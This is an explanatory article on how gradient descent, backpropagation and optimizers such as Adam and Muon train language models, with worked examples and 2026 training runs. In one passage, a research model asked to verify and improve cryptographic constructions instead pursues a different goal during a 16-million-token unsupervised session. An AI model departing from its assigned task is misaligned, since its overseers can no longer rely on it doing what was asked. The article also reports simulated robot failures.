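# Gradient descent and how a simple update rule can produce complex, flexible AI capabilities

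## Neural networks, parameters and loss

Gradient descent is a method for reducing a number that depends on many adjustable quantities. At each step, one works out how the number would change if each quantity moved slightly, then moves them all a little in the direction that lowers it. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy described the idea in 1847 as a way of solving systems of equations. Engineers now use it to make nearly every AI system in wide use. The number they lower, called the loss, measures a neural network's error. The adjustable quantities are the network's parameters, or weights. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theories about language models, reports that the largest models have trillions of parameters.

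The builders of such a system choose the form of the network, the data and the measure of error. They do not write rules for translating a sentence or proving a theorem. If the finished system can do these things, it is because gradient descent found parameter values that make them possible.

### Layers and parameters

A neural network is a mathematical function: a list of numbers goes in and another list comes out. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, define it as a composition of simple linear and nonlinear transformations. The usual building block is the layer. It multiplies its input $x$ by a table of numbers $W$, adds a list of numbers $b$, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\varphi$ to each result:

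$$h = \varphi(Wx + b)$$

The next layer takes $h$ as its input, and so on through dozens or hundreds of layers. The entries of $W$ and $b$ are parameters. A common choice for $\varphi$ is the function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Changing one parameter can change what a network computes, even when the network's form stays the same. For example, the first layer of a very small network might multiply its input by 1 and by −1 and replace any negative result with 0, and the second layer might add the two results. An input of 3 gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3, and an input of −3 gives 0 and 3, which also add up to 3. The network computes the absolute value. If one parameter changes so that the second layer subtracts the second result instead of adding it, inputs of 3 and −3 give 3 and −3, and the network returns its input unchanged.

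This would not work without the nonlinear step. Multiplying by one table and then by another is the same as multiplying once by their product, so a purely linear network with a hundred layers can do no more than one with a single layer, and neither can compute an absolute value. With the nonlinear step, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. Mathematicians proved this in 1989, which Gan and colleagues point out was some 33 years before ChatGPT. The theorem guarantees that good parameter values exist but gives no way of finding them, and much the same guarantee holds for a big enough lookup table.

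Before training, engineers set each parameter to a random value, typically drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so the untrained network's output is meaningless. The randomness prevents units in the same layer from duplicating each other. If two such units began with identical parameters and identical connections, every later adjustment would change them identically, and one of them would be redundant throughout training.

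### Tokens, transformers and attention

A language model works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. The model assigns each token a list of numbers, which are also parameters. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017 and whose distinctive component is attention. At each position in the text, the network scores how well the current token matches each earlier one, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and collects information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. In "Marie filled the kettle because she wanted tea", the position of "she" might draw most of its information from "Marie". The shares are different for every text, but the parameters that produce them stay fixed once training ends. Ordinary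 layers like those described above then process each position separately, and the two steps alternate many times. At the end, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

### Loss

Training needs a score for those probabilities, and the standard one is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{actual next token})$$

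If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. At 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at 1 it is zero. Confident mistakes produce a high loss, such as 6.9 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.001. A freshly initialised model spreads its probability almost evenly, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens its loss starts at about 11.5. The loss on a body of text is the average over all its tokens.

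The loss uses logarithms because they turn products into sums. The probability a model assigns to a passage is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token in turn, so lowering the average loss on a passage is the same as raising the probability of the whole passage.

Researchers call this loss cross-entropy. On average, it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose that after some phrase the next word is "tea" three times in four and "coffee" otherwise. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.75 has an average loss of 0.56 on this phrase, while one that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.65. A model can get below 0.56 only by using something in the earlier text that helps predict which drink comes next. Because text is never fully predictable, even a perfect model has a loss above zero.

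During training, a computer uses an efficient method called backpropagation to calculate the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Simon and colleagues stress that the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, and that researchers can record every parameter and slope at any moment. In their view, the obstacle to a theory is the complexity of how these ingredients interact, which is nonlinear and involves enormous numbers of parameters at once.

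### Training data, test data and the two stages

A model could reach a low loss on its training data, the text used to compute the updates, by memorizing it. Researchers therefore also measure the loss on test data, which they keep out of training. Doing well on such unseen data is called generalization. *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, an article in MIT Technology Review, illustrates the problem with dots on a chart. A straight line may miss some of the dots, while a wiggly line can pass through every one and still be far from the next dot added. Statisticians call the second failure overfitting.

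Many neural networks are overparameterized, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit their training data. This ought to make overfitting worse. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through ten points in exactly one way, but one with fifty can do it in infinitely many, and most of those swing wildly between the points. Yet Simon and colleagues note that these networks generalize better than classical theories can guarantee. It is less clear whether the largest language models are overparameterized, since their training text can run to trillions of tokens and may outnumber their parameters.

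Developers generally train language models in two stages, both of which use gradient descent. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast mixture of web pages, books, code and scientific articles. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but makes an awkward assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions, as lists of questions on the web often do. Post-training then adjusts the same parameters using chosen examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which a score for each output replaces the known next token as the training signal. Gan and colleagues treat the two stages separately, as "training" and "alignment".

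### What the procedure had produced by late 2026

Models produced this way now do advanced work in mathematics and machinery, although this description includes nothing about either subject. Two examples date from the autumn of 2026.

On 5 October 2026 the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which gives faster algorithms for two classical problems. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. The second, APSP, is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of $n$ points, and the textbook methods take about $n^3$ steps. Decades of effort had produced only marginal gains, and a branch of complexity theory relied on the hypotheses that neither exponent could be lowered. The new algorithms lower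 them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, which refutes both hypotheses and several others that depended on them. The importance of the result is theoretical, because for a billion numbers the gain on 3SUM is less than two percent, and the overhead of the new method would outweigh it.

An internal research model at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found the core algorithm. An employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security relies on the hardness of a related problem. After a session of 16 million output tokens without human input, the model instead produced an algorithm that undermines that assumed hardness. The algorithm adapts Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for multiplying matrices, which uses an identity from 1981, and skips operations that contribute only to unwanted parts of the answer. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this kind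 of approach with other identities and failed. They then simplified and strengthened the model's version, and Claude later verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. The model drew heavily on published human work, but it also chose the identity that made the approach succeed and carried the argument through. Three weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof of another central assumption of the field, the exponential time hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who originally proposed it, told AFP in an interview published by The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* that he would have preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain the thinking behind it.

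The other example, from the physical world, is Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists among the model's results two solved problems in the physics of black holes and three working electronic devices that it designed from scratch. The model also controls robots, including on tasks for which it had no explicit training. It may have learned a good deal about these tasks indirectly, since a large body of text and code contains plenty about robots and how to control them. The model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, against 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 29.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It also beat most of the systems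 that engineers had built specifically for robots.

The same family of models can fail at things a child would get right. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models, including Fable 5.1, in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misread their surroundings, and the smaller model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The experimenters designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these rates don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. In a less contrived test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models tried actual office tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.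 Any account of how training produces ability has to cover these failures as well as the proofs.

### Four separate puzzles

How can repeatedly lowering one number, the loss, produce complex, flexible capabilities? This is several questions, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

It is not obvious why training succeeds. Each step uses only the slope of the loss at the current parameter values, in a space with as many dimensions as the model has parameters. Such a search could plausibly get stuck early at a mediocre setting, and for decades many researchers expected it to.

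When many parameter settings fit the training data equally well, most of them could fail on new data, as the wiggly line does. Something other than the fit must therefore explain why some networks also work on new data.

Cross-entropy also depends only on the probability the model gives the correct next token, so it is far from obvious that lowering it should produce abilities as varied as improving on a 1982 matrix algorithm and steering a robot's arms. Perhaps predicting text well enough requires such abilities, or perhaps they come mostly from the later training on rewards.

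The loss measures a network's performance only on the training set. Two networks can have exactly the same loss on every training text and behave differently on an input unlike any of them, and the loss does not favour one network over the other.

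## The gradient and the update rule

All four puzzles concern what happens when a computer applies one short formula hundreds of thousands of times. To write it down, collect all the parameters of a network into one long list, $\theta$, and let $L(\theta)$ be the loss. The gradient, $\nabla L(\theta)$, is a second list of the same length. Each entry is the slope of the loss with respect to one parameter: how much the loss changes per unit of change in that parameter, when the change is tiny and all the other parameters stay where they are. If the slope is positive, raising the parameter raises the loss, and if it is negative, raising the parameter lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves every parameter against its slope:

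$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

The people running the training choose the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of the step. If the step is small enough, no other step of the same length lowers the loss more.

### One step by hand

The smallest network that shows how this works has two weights and no nonlinear step. It multiplies its input $x$ by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, so its output is $f = w_2 w_1 x$. Suppose the only training example has $x = 2$ and target 3, and the loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(f - 3)^2$. With $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 1$, the output is 1, which is 2 too low, and the loss is 2.

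The slope is −4 for $w_1$ and −2 for $w_2$. Both are negative, so both weights should rise, and $w_1$ should rise twice as far. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w_1$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and $w_2$ from 1 to 1.2. The output becomes 2.16 and the loss falls to 0.35. A second step, with the slopes recomputed at the new weights, reduces the loss to about 0.0003.

The table compares three learning rates for the first step. The last column gives the loss expected if the slopes stayed constant throughout the step.

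| Learning rate | New $w_1$ | New $w_2$ | Output | Loss | Loss if slopes stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.16 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 10 | 24.5 | −8 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate is almost exact. At 0.1, it overstates the improvement, though the step still helps a great deal. At 0.5, the estimated loss is negative, which is impossible for this loss, and the real step overshoots and makes the loss twelve times its starting value. These errors arise because the slope for $w_1$ depends on $w_2$ and vice versa. Each slope is calculated with the other weight held fixed, but the rule changes both. In large models as well as this one, too small a learning rate is safe but slow, and too large a one can make training unstable.

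Any two weights whose product is 1.5 solve this problem perfectly, such as 1.5 and 1, or 15 and 0.1. After two steps the weights are about 1.10 and 1.35, because that solution is close to the starting weights.

### Backpropagation

One could find the slope for $w_1$ by raising $w_1$ slightly, running the network again and seeing how the loss changed. Backpropagation finds the slopes for all the parameters at once by working backwards through the calculation the network has already done. It relies on the chain rule of calculus. By this rule, if one quantity affects another only through a third, the overall slope is the product of the two slopes along the way.

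In the forward pass, the computer calculates the intermediate result $h = w_1 x = 1$, then the output $f = w_2 h = 1$, then the loss, and keeps $h$ in memory. The backward pass starts from the loss:

1. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is $f - 3 = -2$.
2. Since $f = w_2 h$, the slope of the output with respect to $w_2$ is $h = 1$. Multiplying by the −2 from the first step gives −2, the slope for $w_2$.
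3. By the same reasoning, the slope of the output with respect to $h$ is $w_2 = 1$, so the slope of the loss with respect to $h$ is also −2.
4. Since $h = w_1 x$, the slope of $h$ with respect to $w_1$ is $x = 2$. Multiplying by the −2 from the third step gives −4, the slope for $w_1$.

The third step computes the slope for $h$, which is an intermediate value rather than a parameter. Because $w_1$ can affect the loss only through $h$, this slope is the only information about the later computation needed to find the first layer's slopes. In a larger network, $h$ is a list of thousands of numbers and each multiplication involves a table of weights, but the procedure is the same. Each layer uses the slopes for its output to compute the slopes for its weights and its input, then passes the input slopes to the layer before it.

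When a quantity affects the loss by more than one route, its slope is the sum of the slopes from each route. *What loss.backward() actually does* (Rillo, 2026) illustrates this with $L = (a \cdot b) \cdot a$, where $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. Each occurrence of $a$ contributes a slope of 6, so the slope for $a$ is 12. A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text, so the slope for each weight is a sum over thousands of positions.

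Backpropagation takes far less computation than testing the parameters one at a time. For an ordinary layer, the forward pass needs one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass does about twice that work, once to find the weight's own slope and once to pass slopes back to the previous layer. Computing the full gradient, including the forward pass, therefore takes about three times as much work as a forward pass, however many parameters there are. Testing each parameter needs a separate forward pass. If a forward pass took one second, testing all the parameters of a 379-billion-parameter model would take about 12,000 years per step. Backpropagation needs more memory, because the computer must keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them, or recalculate some of them.

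Cauchy's 1847 method lacked an efficient way to compute the slopes of a function built from many layers. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa supplied one in the 1970s while studying how rounding errors build up in long calculations. Paul Werbos developed the idea independently during his doctoral work in the same decade, and in 1982 applied it to multilayer networks in the form that is now standard. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous with a 1986 paper in Nature, which showed that networks trained this way form useful internal representations of their inputs. Researchers were slow to accept the method. Critics expected the search to get stuck, and they also objected that real neurons seemed to send all-or-nothing signals, and that a function that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful slope.

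### Mini-batches and momentum

Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all the training data, so in practice each step uses the gradient on a new random sample, called a mini-batch or batch. This method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro proved, for a closely related problem, that a step-by-step search can reach its target even if every measurement is noisy, provided that the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

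The batch gradient equals the true gradient plus a random error that averages to zero. The error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves it. The learning rate should change with the batch size too. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip company Nvidia, scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which keeps the random part of each step the same size. Developers like large batches because they can split one batch across thousands of chips, let each chip compute the gradient on its own share, and average the results.

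Momentum is the simplest change to the step itself. The optimizer, the exact rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, keeps a running average of recent gradients and steps along that:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1 - \beta) g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the batch gradient at step $t$, and $\beta$ is typically 0.9, so the average covers roughly the last ten steps. If the slope stays at 1, the average is 1, but if it alternates between 1 and −1, the average is only about a twentieth of that size. Momentum therefore preserves movement in a steady direction and damps movement that keeps reversing, whether from batch noise or from steps that jump back and forth across a narrow valley.

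### Adam and weight decay

Under the plain rule, a parameter with a slope of 10 moves a thousand times as far as one with a slope of 0.01. In a deep network the typical size of the slopes can differ greatly from one part to another, so a learning rate that is safe for the steepest parameters barely moves the others. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, gives each parameter a step size of its own. Alongside the momentum average it keeps a running average of the squared slope:

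$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$$

Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first, so Adam corrects them:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

The step is then

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. All of these operations apply to each parameter separately.

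Dividing by the typical size of the slope removes the slope's scale. On the first step the fraction is 1 or −1, so in the two-weight example Adam with a learning rate of 0.1 raises both weights by 0.1, to 0.6 and 1.1, even though one slope is twice the other. The loss falls only to 1.41, so Adam does worse than the plain rule in this example. It helps when slopes differ by factors of thousands. After many steps the fraction depends on how consistent the slope's sign has been, so a parameter whose slope always has the same sign moves at nearly the full learning rate, and one whose slope keeps changing sign hardly moves. Adam also uses more memory than the plain rule, because it stores two extra numbers for every parameter.

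Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by the factor $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is another number that developers choose. A weight that does little to lower the loss drifts towards zero. Under the plain rule, adding a penalty on large weights to the loss has the same effect, but Adam would rescale the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient. AdamW, the usual version today, avoids this by shrinking the weights separately from the gradient step.

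### Muon

Adam treats the parameters as an unstructured list, but most of them are entries in tables that multiply a layer's input. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this structure. The momentum for a whole table is itself a table, $M$, and mathematicians can split any table into a sum of simple patterns, each of which links one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output with a certain strength:

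$$M = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The strengths, called singular values, are the entries of $\Sigma$. Muon sets them all to 1 and keeps the patterns, so the step is $U V^\top$.

A two-by-two table of slopes with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) shows how Muon differs from Adam. The table contains a strong pattern, of strength 1.9, in the sum of the two inputs, and a weak one, of strength 0.1, in their difference. Adam's first step replaces each entry with 1, which leaves only the strong pattern. Muon produces the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contain both patterns equally. The layer therefore also learns from the weak pattern, which a few dominant patterns would otherwise overwhelm.

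Calculating the patterns exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with repeated matrix multiplications, which suit AI chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a ten-round procedure in which each round replaces every strength $s$ with $as + bs^3 + cs^5$. The first eight rounds use coefficients that raise small strengths quickly. The last two use $a = 2$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = 0.5$, which turn a strength of 0.5 first into 0.83 and then into 0.999. DeepSeek applies Muon to most of the network and keeps AdamW for a few parts, such as the lists of numbers that represent tokens.

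### When Muon helps

Muon usually reaches a lower loss than AdamW on the same amount of data. *When Does Muon Actually Win? (2026)* compared the two on two small language models and two image models, and Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 matched pairs. Khona and colleagues found the same in language models with up to 72 billion parameters. The gap grew with batch size. Muon still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW became unstable or used data inefficiently. Khona's team suspects that Adam's running average of squared slopes becomes a poor guide to step size when large batches leave so little noise in the gradient, but they did not test this directly.

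Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, offer a mathematical reason for the advantage. They compare the drop in loss that theory guarantees for one plain gradient step with the drop it guarantees for a step like Muon's. The second is larger when a layer's gradient spreads over many patterns while the layer's inputs vary mostly along a few directions. They measure the gradient's spread by dividing the square of the patterns' summed strengths by the sum of their squared strengths, which gives 1 for a single pattern and $n$ for $n$ equally strong ones. In a small transformer, both conditions held throughout training. This explains an advantage over plain gradient descent, but not over Adam. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) relates Muon's lead over Adam to a property of the loss landscape that favours Muon more strongly when the data is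 more imbalanced. Natural text is imbalanced in this way, with some kinds of example much more common than others.

Muon can reach a lower loss than AdamW on the same number of tokens and still take longer to train, because its extra matrix multiplications take time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, they took up more than half of the training time. When the two optimizers had equal time instead of equal data, Muon still led on images but AdamW led on language. Muon's results also worsened more than AdamW's when the settings were chosen at random from a fixed list. The extra time should matter less in the largest runs, because the optimizer does the same work per step regardless of batch size.

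Muon's advantage can also disappear in later training. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that Muon's models were better after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) when pretraining data was limited, but AdamW's were better when there was enough data. Larger models needed less data per parameter for AdamW to overtake Muon. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) found in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* that switching to Muon to fine-tune models pretrained with Adam damages their knowledge, and that stronger updates do more damage. Even the benchmark results of Khona and colleagues are mixed. Their 72-billion-parameter model trained with Muon on double-sized batches averaged higher than the AdamW version on coding tests (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

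Many developers have nevertheless switched to Muon. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026)* reports that GLM 5, Kimi K3 and its own model all benefited from a variant that treats each of the parallel attention units in a layer separately. There is strong evidence that Muon gets more out of each token in pretraining, but much weaker evidence that it makes a better finished model, and at least one large project of late 2026 stayed with AdamW.

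### A training run in numbers

That project is the work of the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. *K2-Horizon (2026)* documents six open models, and the team has published their weights, training data, code and logs. The largest, a mixture of experts, has 379 billion parameters. Most of its layers contain 192 alternative blocks of parameters, and the network selects eight of them for each token, so only about 24 billion parameters are active at a time.

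In pretraining, the model processed 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Other models had generated much of this material. Each batch held 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 34 million tokens, roughly as much text as 250 novels. The team trained for 450,000 steps with AdamW, using $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and a weight decay of 0.073. Every step adjusted all 379 billion parameters, so the run made about 170 quadrillion adjustments.

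The learning rate rose to 0.00014 over the first 4,500 steps and stayed there, apart from a short new warm-up when the team changed the data mixture at step 210,000. Weight decay, multiplied by the learning rate, shrinks each weight by about one part in 100,000 per step, so a weight that received no other correction would halve in about 68,000 steps. The software scaled the gradient down whenever its overall length exceeded 1, which happened on 1.5% of steps before the data change and 0.5% after it. The team returned the run to an earlier saved copy 40 times, mostly after the loss suddenly jumped.

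With a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, an untrained model of this kind has a loss of around 12.4. At the end of the 450,000 steps, the loss averaged 0.98, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 38% for the correct next token.

The team found its settings largely by trial. In experiments on small models, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of active parameters, and the team used this pattern to choose the rate for the large model. It had first planned batches twice as large. In small-scale tests, halving the batch lowered the final training loss by 3 to 5%, but it improved results on held-out data by at most about 1%, and in one of three tests the smaller batch did very slightly worse.

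The computers were servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each. Pretraining took about $2 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, using a common estimate of six per active parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of similar scale that used Muon. The model has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, using 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Batches grew from 101 million to 134 million tokens, so the run needed only about 139,000 steps.

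### In what sense the search is blind

People often call gradient descent a blind search, and in several respects it is. The rule uses only the current slopes and does not calculate the loss at the new position before moving, so a learning rate of 0.5 ruined the two-weight network without warning. The K2 Team had to add a separate program that checked the recent losses every half hour and restarted the run if they had risen sharply.

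The optimizer also has almost no memory. With the team's settings, Adam averages the slopes over roughly the last ten steps and their squares over roughly the last twenty. Older steps affect training only through the current parameters. The optimizer cannot deliberately raise the loss now to reach a better region later, although noise, momentum or an oversized step may move it there by accident. People do whatever planning there is by choosing the data, its order and the learning rate.

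The formula has no term for abilities such as grammar or arithmetic, or for whether a statement is true. If one change would improve the model's spelling and another its algebra, and a step of the same size in either direction would lower the loss on the batch equally, the rule treats the two changes the same. An ability can develop only if the small changes that build it lower the loss along the way, or are side effects of changes that do.

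In another sense the search is well informed. Trying random changes would show only whether each change as a whole made the loss better or worse. Backpropagation gives every parameter its own correction, with a direction and a size, which for the K2 model means 379 billion corrections per step. The corrections also depend on the input. If a unit outputs zero for a token because its nonlinear step has cut it off, the weights feeding it receive no correction from that token, and neither do the weights of an expert that the network did not select. A mistake in a line of code therefore mostly changes the parameters that helped produce it. The corrections don't account for how they will combine, because each is calculated as if all the other parameters stayed fixed.

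## Why training rarely gets stuck, and when it does

The update rule stops wherever all the slopes are zero, even if the loss there is high. The loss landscape is the loss seen as a surface over all possible parameter settings. For a network with two weights, it could be a clay model on a table, where the weights give the position and the loss gives the height.

A local minimum is a flat point where every small move raises the loss or leaves it unchanged, though the loss may be much lower somewhere else. A saddle point is also flat, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, as at the top of a mountain pass.

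The two-weight network above, with input 2 and target 3, has a saddle where both weights are zero. The output there is 0 and the loss is 4.5. Both slopes are zero because the slope for each weight is a multiple of the other weight. Raising both weights lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it. The minima lie along two curves where the weights multiply to 1.5, one with both weights positive and one with both negative.

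Gradient descent can get stuck at this saddle. If the weights start at 0.5 and −0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, they stay equal and opposite as they shrink to zero, and the loss settles at 4.5. But if the second weight starts at −0.499, the run moves away from the saddle and reaches a valley floor in about twenty steps.

### Saddles are common and poor minima are rare

A ball rolling down a line with many dips usually stops in one that isn't the lowest, and critics of backpropagation expected network training to get stuck the same way. They had some support from theory. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that finding weights that fit the data is NP-complete even for a network of just three threshold units, so no known method is fast on every data set.

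Picturing the loss as a curve over a single line is misleading in high dimensions. A flat point is a local minimum only if the surface doesn't curve downwards in any direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a flat point with 100 directions would be a minimum about once in $10^{30}$ cases. The curvatures of a real network are not independent, so this is only a hint. In 2007 Alan Bray and David Dean did the calculation without assuming independence, for a class of random landscapes. They found that flat points high up almost always have many downward directions, while minima cluster near the lowest possible height. In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues searched for flat points in small image-recognition networks and also found that those with higher loss had a larger share of directions leading down.

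Saddles are also hard to stay on. Near a flat point, movement in a direction with curvature $S$ behaves like gradient descent on $\tfrac{1}{2}Sx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the flat point. The slope is $Sx$, so each step turns $x$ into

$$x - \eta S x = (1 - \eta S)\,x$$

If the surface curves downwards, $S$ is negative and the factor is above 1 at any learning rate, so even the smallest displacement grows. At the saddle of the two-weight network, $S$ is −6 in the downward direction, and at a learning rate of 0.1 a displacement in that direction grows by 60% per step. Jason Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that, for smooth losses and small enough steps, gradient descent from a random starting point has zero probability of ending at a saddle where the surface curves downwards in some direction.

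But the theorem doesn't limit how long the escape takes. With a curvature of −0.01, a displacement grows by a factor of only 1.001 per step, so it needs about 7,000 steps to grow a thousandfold. In 2017 Simon Du and colleagues constructed landscapes with a series of saddles on which plain gradient descent takes time exponential in the number of dimensions. Adding random noise to the parameters fixes this in theory. Batch noise probably helps in the same way in practice, though it is less uniform than the noise in the proofs.

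Poor local minima can still exist. Kenji Kawaguchi proved in 2016 that deep linear networks with squared-error loss have none, but those networks can compute only linear functions, and the result fails once the nonlinear step is added. Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir gave a computer-assisted proof in 2018 that small two-layer networks have poor local minima when they learn to imitate a network with the same number of units, between 6 and 20. In their experiments, training often ended in such minima, but did so much less often when the learning network had slightly more units than it needed.

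### Extra parameters connect the valleys

The two valleys of the two-weight network show why extra units help. To go from weights of 1.5 and 1 to weights of −1.5 and −1, a run would have to cross the ridge between the valleys, and the lowest crossing is the saddle, where the loss is 4.5. A second intermediate unit, with two weights of its own and its contribution added to the output, provides a way around the ridge. The second unit's contribution can gradually grow to 3 while the first unit's weights shrink to zero. The first unit's weights can then turn negative, and its contribution can grow back to 3 while the second unit's shrinks to zero. The output stays at 3 and the loss at zero throughout, so the two valleys are now connected.

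*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) covers the general two-layer linear case. If the network is wide enough to fit its target, the solutions form a continuous surface, and extra width only adds flat directions along it.

For nonlinear networks of practical size, the evidence is mostly experimental. In 2018 two groups, one led by Timur Garipov, the other by Felix Draxler, trained pairs of image networks from different random starting points. The loss rose steeply along the straight line between two finished networks, but both groups found curved paths along which it stayed almost as low as at the ends. Quynh Nguyen proved in 2019 that such paths always exist for a class of networks whose first hidden layer has at least twice as many units as there are training examples, but real networks are rarely that wide. Even if the region of low loss is connected, a training run that starts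 far away may not reach it.

Around 2019 several groups, including those of Simon Du and Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, proved that gradient descent drives the training loss to zero if the network is wide enough. The required width grows as a high power of the number of examples. The proofs work because each parameter in such a wide network barely moves, so the slopes of the output with respect to the parameters stay nearly constant and the problem is almost linear. Ordinary networks reach very low training loss with far fewer units, even on randomly assigned labels, but their parameters move a good deal, and nobody has a proof that covers a typical training run.

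### The steepest valley a learning rate allows

A run can also fail by overshooting. Take the rule above again, now with the surface curving upwards, and a learning rate of 0.1:

- If $S = 15$, the factor $1 - \eta S$ is −0.5. Starting from 1, $x$ becomes −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125, and converges on the minimum while jumping from side to side.
- If $S = 25$, the factor is −1.5. The values are −1.5, 2.25 and −3.375, and after twenty steps $x$ is over 3,000.

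The boundary between converging and diverging is a factor of −1, which occurs when $S = 2/\eta$, or 20 in this case. With many parameters, the curvature differs by direction, and the direction with the largest curvature becomes unstable first. Researchers call this largest curvature, measured at the current parameters, the sharpness. A classical theorem guarantees that the loss falls at every step as long as the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$.

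In the two-weight network, the sharpness at a solution is $4(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. It is 12 when the weights are equal, 13 when they are 1.5 and 1, and about 900 when they are 15 and 0.1. All of these solutions have a loss of zero, but at a learning rate of 0.1 a run can settle only where the sharpness is below 20. At 0.5, the rate that ruined the first step in the earlier example, the limit is 4, and every solution is too sharp for a run to settle there.

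### Real networks drift to the limit

A training run can succeed even after its sharpness reaches $2/\eta$. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) tracked the sharpness of networks trained with plain gradient descent on the full training set, without batch noise. In a small network learning to classify 5,000 images with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness rose steadily from early in training until it reached the limit of 200. The parameters then began to jump back and forth along the steepest direction in growing swings, as in the case of $S = 25$, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. The loss then came down again and continued to fall unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200 for the rest of training.

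The researchers saw this across many architectures and tasks, and named the regime the edge of stability. They also lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped at the new limit of 300, so the learning rate had been limiting it.

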